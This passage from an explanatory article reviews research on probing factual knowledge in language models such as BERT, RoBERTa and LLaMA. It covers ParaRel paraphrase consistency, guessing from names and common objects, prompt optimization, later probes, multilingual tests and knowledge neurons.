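| Nissan Livina Geniss (maker) | Nissan | Nissan, Renault, Renault | 1 of 3 |
| iCloud (developer) | Apple | Microsoft, Google, Sony | 0 of 3 |
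| Yahoo! Messenger (developer) | Yahoo | Microsoft, Microsoft, Microsoft | 3 of 3 |
| Wales (capital) | Cardiff | Cardiff, Cardiff, Cardiff | 3 of 3 |

The patterns for Pauw, a Dutch statesman, were "was born in", "is native to" and "is a ___-born person". A tester who used only the first would have concluded that BERT-large knew his birthplace. For iCloud, the answer changed from Google to Sony when the pattern changed from "iCloud, created by ___" to "iCloud was created by ___". The right answer for Yahoo! Messenger is part of the product's name, but all three answers are wrong. They still get a perfect consistency score because they are the same.

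Consistency varied widely between relations, which the averages don't show. BERT-large's Consistency was 92% for "capital of" and 44% for "owned by", with a standard deviation of 23 points across relations. The models also differed on the same relation, with scores for "original language" between 52% and 90%. Accuracy and Consistency were positively correlated, with coefficients from 0.67 for RoBERTa-base to 0.82 for BERT-large.

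### Why did BERT do best?

RoBERTa usually beat BERT on other language tasks at the time, so its lower scores here were unexpected. Elazar and colleagues suggested that the training text was responsible. Wikipedia is the main source for BERT but only a small part of the text for RoBERTa and ALBERT, and training on more text from other sources may make a model forget Wikipedia's facts or expose it to text that contradicts them. They concluded that training bigger models on more data does not always help.

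Another of their experiments fits the first part of this explanation. They tested four RoBERTa-style models that other researchers had trained on samples of Wikipedia and books containing between one million and one billion tokens. The billion-token model reached 38.0% accuracy and 50.6% consistency, both within two points of the public RoBERTa-base, and its Consistent-Acc of 18.0% was slightly higher than the public model's. The public model had trained on far more text, with almost no gain on this test. This is suggestive, but the three model families also differ in design and training procedure, and no experiment in the study varied the share of Wikipedia while holding the rest fixed.

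The smallest of the four models, trained on one million tokens of text, had 37.1% consistency, higher than the 29.8% and 31.5% of the models trained on 10 million and 100 million. Yet its accuracy was 11.2%, about half that of the majority baseline. It also had far fewer parameters than the others, so training data was not the only difference between them. Still, it is another case where a model can be relatively consistent because it has learned little.

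Later results give less support to the warning about bigger models. On their corrected version of ParaRel, Hagström and colleagues measured 75% accuracy and 71% consistency for the largest LLaMA model, which Meta released in 2023, compared with 48% and 60% for BERT-large. The scores in the table above show what masked models could do in 2021 and are no guide to current systems. The failure has not disappeared, however, and *Hallucination-R1* (2026) is about language models that answer a question correctly and then get a paraphrase of it wrong.

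### Syntax and internal representations

Earlier research had shown that models like BERT learn a good deal of grammar in pretraining. A model that knows grammar well might be expected to recognize the same statement in a different construction. To test this, Elazar and colleagues used software to find the chain of grammatical links between subject and object in every pattern. They then compared pairs of patterns that share their main words but not that chain, and pairs that share both and differ only in details such as tense and word order.

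When only the syntax differed, BERT-large gave matching answers 67.5% of the time. When the syntax was also the same, making the two patterns about as similar as they can be, it still did so only 78.7% of the time. Across all the models, scores ranged from 51.7% to 69.7% for pairs with different syntax and from 67.3% to 81.1% for pairs with the same syntax. These subsets contain different patterns from the full test, so the scores are not directly comparable with BERT-large's overall score of 61.1%.

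Before BERT outputs a word for a blank, it represents the blank as a long list of numbers, called a vector. Elazar and colleagues plotted BERT-large's vectors for the "capital" relation and found that most lay near others from the same pattern, whatever the country. If the vectors mainly encoded knowledge about the subject, those for "The capital of Wales is ___" and "Wales's capital, ___" should instead lie close together, and far from those for France. For the other relations, the team used a clustering algorithm to group the vectors, and the groups also followed the patterns more closely than the subjects.

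The evidence suggests that this arrangement does not cause the inconsistency. BERT-large's answers for "capital" are highly consistent even though its vectors cluster by pattern. How neatly the vectors clustered had almost no correlation with how consistent the answers were, except in BERT-large-wwm, where the correlation was 0.395. The researchers interpreted this to mean that distance between vectors mostly reflects features of the sentence that do not affect the answer. The part of the vector that determines the answer may be too small to show up in a plot of the whole vector.

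### Training for consistency

Elazar and colleagues next tried to make BERT more consistent with extra training. Training adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to reduce a number called the loss. They could not simply use the number of paraphrase pairs that lead to different top answers as the loss, because a tiny adjustment to the parameters usually leaves every top answer, and therefore the count, unchanged. The count then gives no indication of how to adjust the parameters to reduce it.

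They therefore compared the whole probability distributions over the candidate set instead of just the top answers. The usual measure for this is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the candidates o,

D(P‖Q) = Σₒ P(o) log [P(o) / Q(o)]

This is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Because D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) generally differ, the team added the two. If Qᵢ is the model's distribution for pattern i, the consistency loss is the sum over all pairs of patterns:

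L_c = Σᵢ﹤ⱼ [D(Qᵢ‖Qⱼ) + D(Qⱼ‖Qᵢ)]

The loss is only a proxy for the score. Suppose one prompt gives Showtime a probability of 51% and HBO 49%, and its paraphrase reverses those probabilities. The top answers differ, but the loss is less than 0.002 (with natural logarithms). If the first prompt instead gives 90% and 10% and the paraphrase 60% and 40%, the top answers agree, but the loss is about 0.54. Training can therefore change the model's predictions substantially for pairs whose top answers already match, and very little for some pairs whose top answers differ.

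There is a more serious problem. Nothing in L_c refers to the right object, so a model could bring it to zero by returning the same distribution for every prompt, much like the majority baseline. To prevent this, the team kept up BERT's original masked-word training at the same time. The total loss was

L = λL_c + L_MLM

where L_MLM is the masked-word loss and λ sets the weight of the consistency loss. They tried masked-word training both on Wikipedia text and on sentences generated from the ParaRel patterns, and the generated sentences worked better.

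The team trained BERT-base on three relations ("original language", "named after" and "original network"), used three more to choose the settings, and tested on the remaining 25. They avoided location relations in training because many of ParaRel's relations concern places, and the same place names would have appeared in both training and testing. They chose the final model by Consistent-Acc rather than Consistency.

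| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Consistent-Acc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 24.4 | 100.0 | 24.4 |
| BERT-base before extra training | 45.6 | 58.2 | 27.3 |
| Full method | 47.4 | 64.0 | 33.2 |
| Without the consistency loss | 46.9 | 60.9 | 30.9 |
| Consistency loss over the whole vocabulary | 46.5 | 62.0 | 31.1 |
| Without the masked-word loss | 16.9 | 80.8 | 9.1 |

Consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0% on relations that the model had not trained on, and Consistent-Acc rose by 5.9 points, with no drop in accuracy. The gains were statistically significant. But the new consistency loss accounted for only part of each gain. Without it, more masked-word training on ParaRel-style sentences still raised Consistency by 2.7 points and Consistent-Acc by 3.6.

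When Elazar and colleagues removed the masked-word loss, Consistency rose to 80.8% but Accuracy fell to 16.9%, well below the majority baseline. Ranking by Consistency alone would have made this the best model in the experiment. The team concluded that masked-word training keeps the model from forgetting what it had learned.

They had hoped that a more consistent model would also do better at practical tasks. To test this, they trained the improved BERT further on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and tested it on reworded versions of SQuAD's questions. It did no better than ordinary BERT. SQuAD supplies a passage containing the answer, so consistent recall may matter less there than in some other tasks, but the experiment gives no evidence that the benefit carries over to other uses.

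### No option to return nothing

ParaRel's set-up of relations, patterns and triples was easy to reuse, and *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) adapted it to multilingual models. Elazar and colleagues acknowledged that an ordinary knowledge base can return several answers to a query, or none, and that their test covers neither case.

BERT-large gave Microsoft, Google and Sony as the developer of iCloud. Its best response would have been no answer, but the scoring doesn't allow for one. The team doubted that a probability threshold would solve this especially well, because the models hadn't been trained to signal when they lack an answer.

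## What does a right or wrong answer show about a model's knowledge?

To judge whether a model should have abstained, a tester has to know whether the model had the answer. LAMA and ParaRel count a right answer as knowledge of the fact and a wrong answer as a lack of it. But a model can guess correctly, or miss a fact that it would have recalled with a different prompt. If an abstention test relies on these results, the questions the model should answer can include some it only guessed, and the questions it should decline can include some whose answers it has stored.

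### Guesses from names

Jean Marais, Daniel Ceccaldi, Orane Demazis, Sylvia Lopez and Annick Alane were all French-speaking actors. BERT-base gave French as the native language of Marais, but Italian for Ceccaldi, Albanian for Demazis, Spanish for Lopez and English for Alane. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) lists these answers as a sign that BERT's answers often depend on the form of a name. If so, the right answer for Marais is weak evidence that BERT had stored any fact about him.

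LAMA-UHN, short for "UnHelpfulNames", was built to measure how much clues in names help models answer LAMA's questions. It leaves out questions whose subjects' names give too much away. The first filter deletes a question if the answer is part of the subject's name, as in a question asking who makes the Apple Watch. This filter removed 12% of all the facts used and 81% of those about manufacturers.

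The second filter removes questions about people if BERT could guess the answer from their names. For Jean Marais, the researchers had BERT complete "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___", then the same sentence with "Marais". If French was among the top three answers for either name, they deleted the question about his native language. They applied this filter to seven relations about people's languages, nationalities and places of birth and death. It removed 63% of the questions about which language a person used.

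On LAMA's facts from T-REx and Google-RE, BERT-base scored 29.2% before filtering, 22.3% after the first filter and 20.2% after both. BERT-large fell from 30.6% to 23.0%. In another experiment, the team replaced each subject's name with a vector representing the person or thing, computed from Wikipedia's text and links, so that BERT never saw the name. This version scored 29.1% before filtering and 28.2% after, which suggests that ordinary BERT's drop came mostly from the names and probably not from the remaining questions being harder.

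Other models show a similar drop. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) gives scores for six models whose developers had added factual knowledge in various ways. All six scored 6 to 9 points lower on the T-REx part of LAMA-UHN than on the T-REx part of LAMA.

However, because the filters remove whole questions, a model that had actually stored the maker of the Apple Watch would get no credit for it on LAMA-UHN. The 20.2% is therefore BERT-base's score on the questions where a right answer is better evidence of knowledge, rather than a corrected estimate of how much it knows.

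### Guesses of the usual object

A model can also score well by naming a typical object for the relation. More than half of LAMA's native-language facts have French as the object, so a model that always answers "French" would get most of them right. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, therefore added a stricter score that computes accuracy separately for each object and then averages the results, so that French counts no more than any other language.

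Suppose a relation has 100 facts, 60 with French as the object and five with each of eight other languages. A model that always answers French gets 60% under the usual score, but 1/9, or 11%, under the stricter one. On the T-REx facts, the baseline that always names the most common object fell from 22.0% to 2.2%. BERT-base fell much less, from 31.1% to 22.8%, and BERT-large from 32.3% to 25.7%. BERT therefore keeps most of its score under a measure that gives little credit for always naming the most common object.

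Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, changed the data instead of the score. Their dataset, WIKI-UNI, has the same 41 relations as LAMA's T-REx part and is about the same size, but each object within a relation appears in the same number of facts. If BERT-large were recalling facts, its answers should have been far more varied on WIKI-UNI than on LAMA.

| Measure, averaged over relations | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
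|---|---|---|
| Facts covered by the five most common correct objects | 48.0% | 7.8% |
| Facts covered by BERT-large's five most common answers | 57.9% | 52.2% |
| BERT-large's precision at 1 | 30.4% | 16.5% |

The correct answers in WIKI-UNI were spread widely, but five answers still made up more than half of BERT-large's predictions in an average relation. In more than half of the relations, the model's answer distributions on the two datasets had a correlation above 0.8.

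The team then hid the subject as well as the object, so BERT-large had to fill the second blank in "___ was born in ___" from the pattern alone. In more than half of the relations, its probabilities had a correlation above 0.6 with its answers when the subject was visible. Cao and colleagues called this "guided guessing", in which the prompt suggests a range of answers and the subject moderately influences which one the model picks.

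Their evidence that BERT often guesses is strong, but BERT could be an unreliable source of facts and still store some. The most common object in a WIKI-UNI relation covers only 1.7% of the facts on average, so a model could not reach 16.5% by always naming it. The subject must have helped, although some of that help may have come from the subject's name. Balancing the data also gives more weight to rare objects. BERT had probably read less about these, so part of the drop may come from facts it never learned rather than from guesses that stopped working.

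ParaRel's design does not prevent guessing either. Its candidate sets limit the answers to the right type, and *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's `Factual' Predictions* (2022) cites a hypothesis by Dufter and colleagues that models do well on such probes by picking the word of that type most similar to the subject. Rewording the prompt does not stop a model from guessing, as ParaRel's majority baseline showed.

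### Wrong answers caused by wording

DirectX is a set of Microsoft programs for games and video. With LAMA's pattern, "DirectX is developed by ___", BERT ranked Intel first, with a log probability of −1.06, and Microsoft second, with −2.21. But it ranked Microsoft first for "DirectX is created by ___" and for "___ released the DirectX", a wording from Wikipedia.

Jiang and colleagues explain that a single prompt gives only a lower bound on a model's knowledge, because the model may have learned a fact from a sentence worded quite differently from the prompt. In their example, a model that learned Barack Obama's birthplace from "The birth place of Barack Obama is Honolulu, Hawaii" may not give it when prompted with "Barack Obama was born in ___".

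To raise the bound, they built LPAQA, the collection that later supplied some of ParaRel's patterns. They gathered up to 40 prompts per relation with each of their methods, then used a separate set of Wikidata facts to choose the best prompt or to combine several. The combination averages the log probabilities that an object receives from different prompts:

s(o) = (1/K) Σᵢ log P(o | promptᵢ)

In the DirectX example, Microsoft's average log probability over the three prompts is −2.07. Intel was not in the top five for the Wikipedia wording, so its log probability there was no higher than −3.19 and its average is at most −2.18. Microsoft therefore ranks first, although LAMA's own pattern favored Intel. An object needs a reasonably high probability with every prompt to get a good average. The best results came from a version that gives more weight to prompts that work well on the training facts.

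| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA's pattern | 31.1% | 32.3% |
| Best single prompt per relation | 34.1% | 39.4% |
| Weighted combination of prompts | 39.6% | 43.9% |
| At least one prompt gives the right answer | 52.6% | 56.1% |

Some tiny changes in wording made a difference. Replacing "plays in ___ position" with "plays at ___ position" raised accuracy on that relation by 23.2 points. For religion, replacing "is affiliated with the ___ religion" with "who converted to ___" raised accuracy by 60 points.

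Some answers are scored as wrong even though they are correct. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, list answers that BERT-base gave with LAMA's patterns. For "Snowdon is located in ___" it gave Wales, which is true, but the recorded object is Europe. It placed the Canadian politician William Lyon Mackenzie King's work in Canada, but the recorded object is Ottawa. For the Dally M Medal it gave "prize" instead of "award". LAMA's pattern for citizenship, "[X] is [Y] citizen", needs an adjective such as "Norwegian", but the recorded objects are names of countries. BERT-base scored 0.0% on this relation, surely more because of the pattern than because of what BERT knows.

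Newer models are still sensitive to wording. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reworded only the wrong options in multiple-choice questions. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, this cut accuracy by about 12% to 13% for models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers found the same sensitivity in frontier models. Multiple choice is a different task from filling in a blank, but here too, whether a model appeared to know a fact depended on wording unrelated to that fact.

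### Do better prompts recall facts or teach them?

LAMA's patterns and most of LPAQA's make sense to human readers, but a model may respond better to prompts that don't. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) uses software to write prompts without regard for grammar. The software puts five or seven filler tokens between the subject and the blank. It then estimates which replacements for a token would make the right objects more probable on a set of training facts, tries the most promising ones and keeps the best. One resulting prompt, for the instruments that musicians play, is "Hall Overton fireplacemade antique son alto ___".

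Software-optimized prompts raised BERT-base's score on LAMA to 43.3%, and Shin and colleagues concluded that BERT contains more factual knowledge than earlier estimates suggested. None of the facts used to optimize the prompts appeared in the test.

Zhong and colleagues went further and dropped the requirement that a prompt consist of tokens at all. BERT turns every token into a vector before processing it, and their method, OptiPrompt, looks for useful vectors directly. It leaves BERT's parameters unchanged and adjusts only the prompt vectors to minimize

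L = −(1/|D|) Σ log P(o | prompt with subject s)

where the sum runs over the pairs of subject s and object o in the training set D for the relation. OptiPrompt reached 48.6% on LAMA, against 42.2% for AutoPrompt in the team's own rerun.

But they doubted that all of these extra points came from stored facts. Keeping the training and test facts separate does not rule out guessing, because facts with the same relation have a lot in common. It had seemed a sufficient safeguard because learning that Dante was born in Florence should reveal nothing about where John Donne was born. Zhong and colleagues showed how well guessing can work with two simple programs that contain no language model. One always named the most common object in the training facts, and scored 17.3% on LAMA. The other, a Naive Bayes classifier, also learned which words in a subject's name go with which objects, and scored 24.6%.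 It got 62.0% of manufacturers right by learning, for example, that BMW makes things with "BMW" in their names. It also learned that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA.

To test whether prompts can exploit such regularities, the team ran OptiPrompt on a network with BERT's design but random parameters. This network had no pretraining and so held no facts, which means any correct answers had to come from the facts used to train the prompts. It scored 19.9%, while pretrained BERT scored 50.8% on the same questions. Nearly all of its correct answers were the relation's most common object.

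BERT may also have stored many of the facts that the random network got right, so subtracting one figure from the other would not measure BERT's knowledge. Zhong and colleagues instead divided LAMA into "easy" and "hard" facts. A fact was easy if the Naive Bayes classifier could predict it, or if either of two partly or fully randomized BERT models could do so after training on the same facts. The rest were hard.

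| BERT-base's accuracy on | LAMA's patterns | LPAQA | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard facts (23,493) | 24.3% | 25.6% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| Easy facts (10,546) | 41.5% | 47.0% | 68.2% | 75.6% |
| All facts (34,039) | 31.1% | 34.1% | 42.2% | 48.6% |

AutoPrompt beat LAMA's patterns by 26.7 points on the easy facts but by only 2.4 on the hard ones, so most of its gain is on facts that could have come from the training data. OptiPrompt gained 8.7 points on the hard facts, about half its overall gain of 17.5 points. The gain on the hard facts is better evidence that LAMA's patterns miss facts BERT has stored.

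The division is only approximate. Zhong and colleagues acknowledged that the hard facts may be predictable from the training data in other ways, and that their method can't show how a model reached a particular answer. The random network may also understate the problem, because effective prompts are harder to find for it. AutoPrompt scored 0% on the random network, yet for six relations it found prompts that made the real BERT give the most common training object more than 95% of the time. One such prompt, "[X] explorers voting municipal → consecrated ___", produced "bishop" for every subject in LAMA's "position held" relation. Shin and colleagues had barred proper nouns and recorded objects from their prompts to prevent this, and admitted that the prompts often just favor the most common answer.

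The wording of a readable prompt can also change which answers a model tends to give. LPAQA's "has the position of a ___" differs from LAMA's pattern only by the word "a", but it made BERT-base answer "bishop" for 50.9% of subjects instead of 9.5%. "Bishop" is correct for 27.3%. Cao and colleagues found that "was born in ___" scored 40.3% for the place where a person worked, while LAMA's "used to work in ___" scored 11.0%. The first prompt asks about birthplace, but the answers it tends to produce fit the data better.

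ParaRel is less exposed to this problem because its patterns were chosen for their meaning, not their scores. By that standard, "was born in" would not count as a paraphrase of "used to work in". ParaRel still has subjects whose names hint at the answer, such as Yahoo! Messenger, and relations where a few objects dominate.

### Later probes

Several groups have built new probes to avoid these problems. *KAMEL* (Kalo and Fichtel, 2022) addresses the most of them. It has 46,800 test questions, 200 for each of 234 Wikidata relations. Answers average 4.86 tokens and can be numbers, such as a year of birth. A question can have up to ten correct answers, and the scoring accepts alternative names, such as "USA" for the United States. Kalo and Fichtel also deleted most facts whose subject contains the object.

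KAMEL is for left-to-right models that write out their answers. The prompt contains up to ten solved examples for the same relation, which show the model how to format a list. Suppose that a person speaks five languages, and a model names four, of which three are right. Its precision is 3/4, or 75%, and its recall is 3/5, or 60%. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

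In this case it is about 67%. LAMA would have accepted one of the five languages and might have marked another as wrong.

The best model in the study, Meta's OPT with 13 billion parameters, had an F1 score of 52.9% on LAMA but only 17.6% on KAMEL. KAMEL's new relations explain only part of this gap, since OPT scored 24.0% on the relations that KAMEL shares with LAMA. KAMEL also asks about many obscure subjects, such as small municipalities and their neighbors. A low score on KAMEL therefore reflects harder facts as well as fewer opportunities to guess.

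A model can still score on KAMEL by guessing, since always naming the most common object gets 9.7%, more than half of OPT's result. OPT did best on the relation "animal breed", at 93%, because most of the animals are racehorses and nearly all of those are Thoroughbreds. When asked for years of birth, it gave valid years, but they were off by 59 years on average.

A model's score also depends on the solved examples it is given. OPT's score on LAMA rose from 39.8% with one example to 52.9% with ten. Cao and colleagues had found that examples help BERT recognize what type of answer a question calls for, but not which answer of that type is right. Some of OPT's gain may also come from recognizing the type of answer. The examples can also mislead the model, since they often contain a single answer even when the test question has several.

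*BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) is designed to work equally well for masked and left-to-right models. It turns each fact into complete statements, one for each possible answer, and checks whether the model assigns the highest probability to the true one. For example, it compares the probabilities of "The capital of Andorra is Andorra la Vella" and the same sentence with other cities as the answer. Because the statements are complete, the answer can appear anywhere in the sentence and have more than one token.

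BEAR has 7,731 facts, or 40,916 in its larger version, and its answers are balanced so that a model gains less by guessing a common one. Wiland and colleagues tested 22 models and concluded that their method can compare causal and masked language models. Choosing from BEAR's list of options, like choosing from ParaRel's candidate sets, is easier than open recall.

Paraphrases often change a sentence's grammar and its information at the same time, which makes it hard to tell why one prompt works better than another. *Dissecting Paraphrases* (2024) presents ConPare-LAMA, a probe that varies the two separately and in the same ways for every relation. The syntax is either clausal, as in "Dante was born in ___", or appositive, as in "Dante, born in ___". The extra information states what kind of thing the subject or object is, as in "The poet Dante was born in the city of ___". In a prompt about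 Snowdon, such information could make clear that the answer should be a continent and not a country. The researchers expected some types of syntax to help a model interpret the question and some additions to be more useful than others.

*What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) introduces MyriadLAMA, which gives each fact many prompts. It tests masked and left-to-right models and measures accuracy, consistency and reliability. The main finding, which extends LPAQA's, is that models hold more knowledge than even the best single template reveals. The paper also reports that instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, made models worse at recalling facts. A chat model can therefore fail on a fact that its pretrained version would have recalled.

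### How many wordings must a model get right?

When a test uses several prompts per fact, the tester has to decide how many right answers count as knowledge. For example, BERT gave Microsoft as the developer of DirectX for two of three wordings of the prompt. It counts as knowing the fact if the tester requires one right answer or a majority, but not if the tester requires all three.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) uses two of these criteria to distinguish encoding a fact from knowing it. A fact is "encoded" if the model can produce it in at least one context, even if only by continuing the original source text. The model has "knowledge" of the fact only if it can answer in every phrasing and in both directions, subject to object and object to subject. If a fact is encoded but not known, the model has failed to recall it, and if it is not encoded, the model never stored it. ParaRel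 does not score the reversed question, but its Consistent-Acc also requires a correct answer in every wording.

A simple calculation shows the effect of each criterion. It assumes that there are nine wordings, close to ParaRel's average, and that the result for one doesn't affect the others. One model hasn't stored the fact and guesses right 10% of the time. Another has stored it but gets 10% of wordings wrong.

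| Criterion | Chance that the guesser passes | Chance that the model with the fact passes |
|---|---|---|
| Right at least once | 61% | almost 100% |
| Right in most wordings (five or more) | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Right in all nine | one in a billion | 39% |

Under these assumptions, the best test is whether a model gets a majority of the answers right. The guesser would pass more than half the time if only one right answer were required, and the model that knows the fact would fail about three times in five if the test required nine.

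The assumption of independence is the weak point. A model that associates "Jean" with French will probably get Jean Marais's native language right in all nine wordings, and so pass even the strictest test without knowing anything about him. A model with a strong preference for a common object will also be right in every wording whenever that object is correct. Adding paraphrases reduces errors caused by wording but does little about these guesses. Detecting them requires changing which facts are tested, as LAMA-UHN does with its name filters and WIKI-UNI does with its balanced objects.

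The criterion for knowing a fact also affects which refusals look like mistakes. If one right answer is enough, more facts count as known and a cautious model will seem to refuse too often, but many of the same refusals will look justified if the model must answer every wording correctly. The same choice arises when a tester repeats one question many times and the answers vary.

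## What has ParaRel shown about later models, other languages and where facts are stored?

Elazar and colleagues tested only masked models from 2018 and 2019, and only in English. Other researchers have since used their paraphrases to test larger models, models that can look facts up, and multilingual models. Some have also used them to study where a model stores a fact. If the same few units respond to every wording of the fact, the model may store it there.

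### Larger models and retrieved text

Before testing newer models, Hagström and colleagues cleaned the data. Some subjects, such as the SNES-CD, had two recorded objects, and some entries were exact duplicates. For example, Wikidata has separate entries for two cars called the Audi R8, so ParaRel contained the same question about its maker twice. The team deleted every entry whose subject-relation pair occurred more than once and dropped the official-language relation. Their version, ParaRel*, has 21,830 facts in 30 relations, down from 23,097 in 31.

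They then compared two ways of making a model more consistent, increasing its size and adding retrieval. They tested size with four versions of LLaMA, a left-to-right model, and retrieval with Atlas. For each prompt, Atlas's retriever finds 20 Wikipedia passages, and its reader, which is based on T5, uses them to choose an answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Right with every pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
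| BERT-large | 48% | 60% | 29% |
| Atlas-base without passages | 41% | 60% | 24% |
| Atlas-base (330 million parameters) | 80% | 74% | 42% |
| Atlas-large (880 million) | 81% | 77% | 47% |
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 67% | 67% | 36% |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | 70% | 68% | 39% |
| LLaMA, 30 billion | 75% | 70% | 42% |
| LLaMA, 65 billion | 75% | 71% | 43% |

Consistency rose by only 4 points from the smallest LLaMA model to the largest, or a little over one point per doubling in size. Retrieval made a bigger difference, adding 14 points to Atlas-base's score and making it more consistent than a LLaMA model with almost 200 times as many parameters. That comparison doesn't measure what is stored in the two models, because the passages Atlas retrieves often contain the answer. The models also had different training data. Atlas had not been trained to answer without passages, but its score without them is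 probably about right, since T5-base, the model it was built from, scored 59%.

Consistency was not a much better sign of knowledge in larger models. The largest LLaMA was 73% consistent on facts it got right with at least one pattern. On facts it never got right, it was 50% consistent, compared with 47% for BERT-large.

These models are from 2022 and 2023, so their scores do not show how consistent current systems are on ParaRel. However, the multiple-choice tests in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* suggest that frontier models are still sensitive to wording.

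### Why the answers still differed

Atlas-base answered more than a quarter of paraphrase pairs inconsistently, even though it could retrieve passages from Wikipedia. One possible reason is that the retriever found different passages for different wordings. On average, two paraphrases of the same question shared 51% of their retrieved passages.

To test this, Hagström and colleagues gave the reader the same relevant passages for every paraphrase of a question. Consistency rose from 74% to 79%, so differences in the passages explained only a small part of the inconsistency. When the fixed passages were about a different subject, consistency fell to 61% and accuracy to 42%, about the same as with no passages.

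The team also looked for causes in the questions. Some patterns are awkward English, such as "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh", and some objects do not fit the sentence, as in "Solar Mass is named after Sun". Some candidate sets contain overlapping answers, such as a city and its country. In other questions, the subject's name contains the answer, as with the Nokia N9.

| Consistency with and without each feature | BERT-large, without | BERT-large, with | LLaMA 65B, without | LLaMA 65B, with |
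|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both patterns awkward | 72% | 32% | 77% | 39% |
| Awkward object | 59% | 45% | 68% | 43% |
| Overlapping candidates | 67% | 51% | 74% | 67% |
| Answer in the subject's name | 55% | 81% | 76% | 86% |

The awkward patterns come from only six relations and the awkward objects from only three, and the groups may differ in other ways. But the gaps are large, so they matter when interpreting a ParaRel score. Poor English and strict scoring of overlapping answers make models look less consistent, and questions that give the answer away make them look more consistent.

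### Training for unseen paraphrases

*UniArk* describes a way to train masked models to be more accurate and consistent on paraphrases they have not seen. The researchers wanted a larger and more varied test than ParaRel, so they created ParaTrex with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. For each relation, they gave the model LAMA's pattern and Wikidata's description and asked for 40 paraphrases, including five of at most seven words and five of more than 15. They removed the ambiguous and repetitive ones and asked again until they had enough.

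ParaTrex has 1,526 patterns for 40 relations, or about 38 per relation. Eleven people checked a sample and accepted 92% of the paraphrases. They correctly rejected 97% of the patterns taken from other relations.

The training method, also called UniArk, leaves the model's parameters unchanged and trains small added layers called adapters. It uses only LAMA's pattern for each relation and tries to correct two biases. The first is the guided guessing that Cao and colleagues described, where the pattern alone makes some objects more likely. To reduce it, UniArk hides the subject or object and trains the adapters to give the leading candidates equal probabilities. The second is a preference for wordings that were common in pretraining. To reduce that, UniArk also runs each prompt with "It is true that" and "It is false that" in front of it, then combines the results, counting a high probability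 after "It is false that" against an answer.

With ordinary adapters, BERT-large had an F1 score of 32.1% with LAMA's pattern, 27.3% with ParaRel's and 24.7% with ParaTrex's. UniArk left the first score unchanged and raised the others to 28.5% and 28.0%. It also raised consistency from 65.2% to 71.3% on ParaRel and from 53.4% to 62.9% on ParaTrex. Most of this gain came from the true and false prefixes. Adding five real paraphrases to the training raised ParaRel consistency by only half a point more.

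When the researchers hid the subject, BERT with ordinary adapters still named the right object 12.8% of the time. With UniArk this fell to 0.04% with no loss of accuracy, so the model had almost stopped guessing from the pattern alone, though it could still guess from the subject's name. The adapters also learned from other facts of the same relation, so some right answers may come from the new training rather than from BERT's memory. Zhong and colleagues raised the same doubt about optimized prompts.

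The team also examined 50 answers about official languages that had been marked wrong. In 21 of them, the model had named an acceptable language that wasn't the one in the data. Hagström and colleagues had dropped the official-language relation from ParaRel*.

### Other languages

In *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, Fierro and Søgaard translated ParaRel's patterns into 45 languages to create mParaRel. They ran the patterns through five translation systems and kept a translation if at least two systems agreed on it. They also kept all valid output from Microsoft's translator, which native speakers had found good in several languages. They took the names of the subjects and objects from Wikidata.

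Fourteen native speakers then reviewed half of the patterns in 11 of the languages. They judged 16% to be wrong and corrected another 20%. The corrections improved consistency and accuracy by only one or two points in a couple of languages and hardly changed the rest, so the lack of review in the other 34 languages may matter less than it seems.

ParaRel's rule that every answer must be a single token would have excluded too many names. Fierro and Søgaard therefore used several blanks for longer names and scored each candidate by the average probability of its tokens:

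p(o | prompt) = (1/l) Σᵢ p(blank i = wᵢ | prompt with l blanks)

where w₁ to w_l are the tokens of object o.

They tested mBERT, a version of BERT trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, and XLM-R, a larger multilingual version of RoBERTa trained on web text in 100 languages. The last column below is the share of paraphrase pairs for which both answers were right.

| Model and language | Accuracy | Consistency | Both answers right |
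|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, English | 32% | 53% | 24% |
| mBERT, English | 35% | 53% | 28% |
| mBERT, simplified Chinese | 27% | 51% | 20% |
| mBERT, Japanese | 15% | 52% | 10% |

mBERT, which was trained on many languages, was at least as consistent in English as BERT, but its consistency averaged only 43% across languages. XLM-R had the same average and varied less between languages. Both models were more consistent in English than in most other languages. Scores outside English were generally low, except in Vietnamese.

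mBERT was about as consistent in Japanese as in English, but partly because it often gave the same common wrong answer to every paraphrase.

The scores in the table are for prompts without a final period, because punctuation varied across the translations. Adding a period raised BERT's accuracy in English from 32% to 39% and its consistency from 53% to 57%. The period does not change a prompt's meaning, but it affected accuracy more than many of the paraphrases that researchers study.

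### Looking for a fact inside BERT

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) used ParaRel to look for the parts of BERT that store a fact. BERT-base has 12 layers, each containing a feed-forward network with 3,072 units called neurons. Each neuron has an activation, a number that depends on the input. Earlier research had suggested that these networks work like lookup tables, with certain inputs activating a neuron that then adds its own vector to the network's output.

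A single prompt isn't enough to find the neurons for a fact, because many neurons respond to grammar or to particular words. Dai and colleagues assumed that paraphrases of a fact share the neurons that express it but not the ones that respond to the wording. Their method has four steps:

1. Take the different ParaRel prompts for one fact, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin).
2. For each prompt, calculate how much each neuron contributes to the probability of the right answer.
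3. Keep the neurons that score above 20% of the highest score for that prompt.
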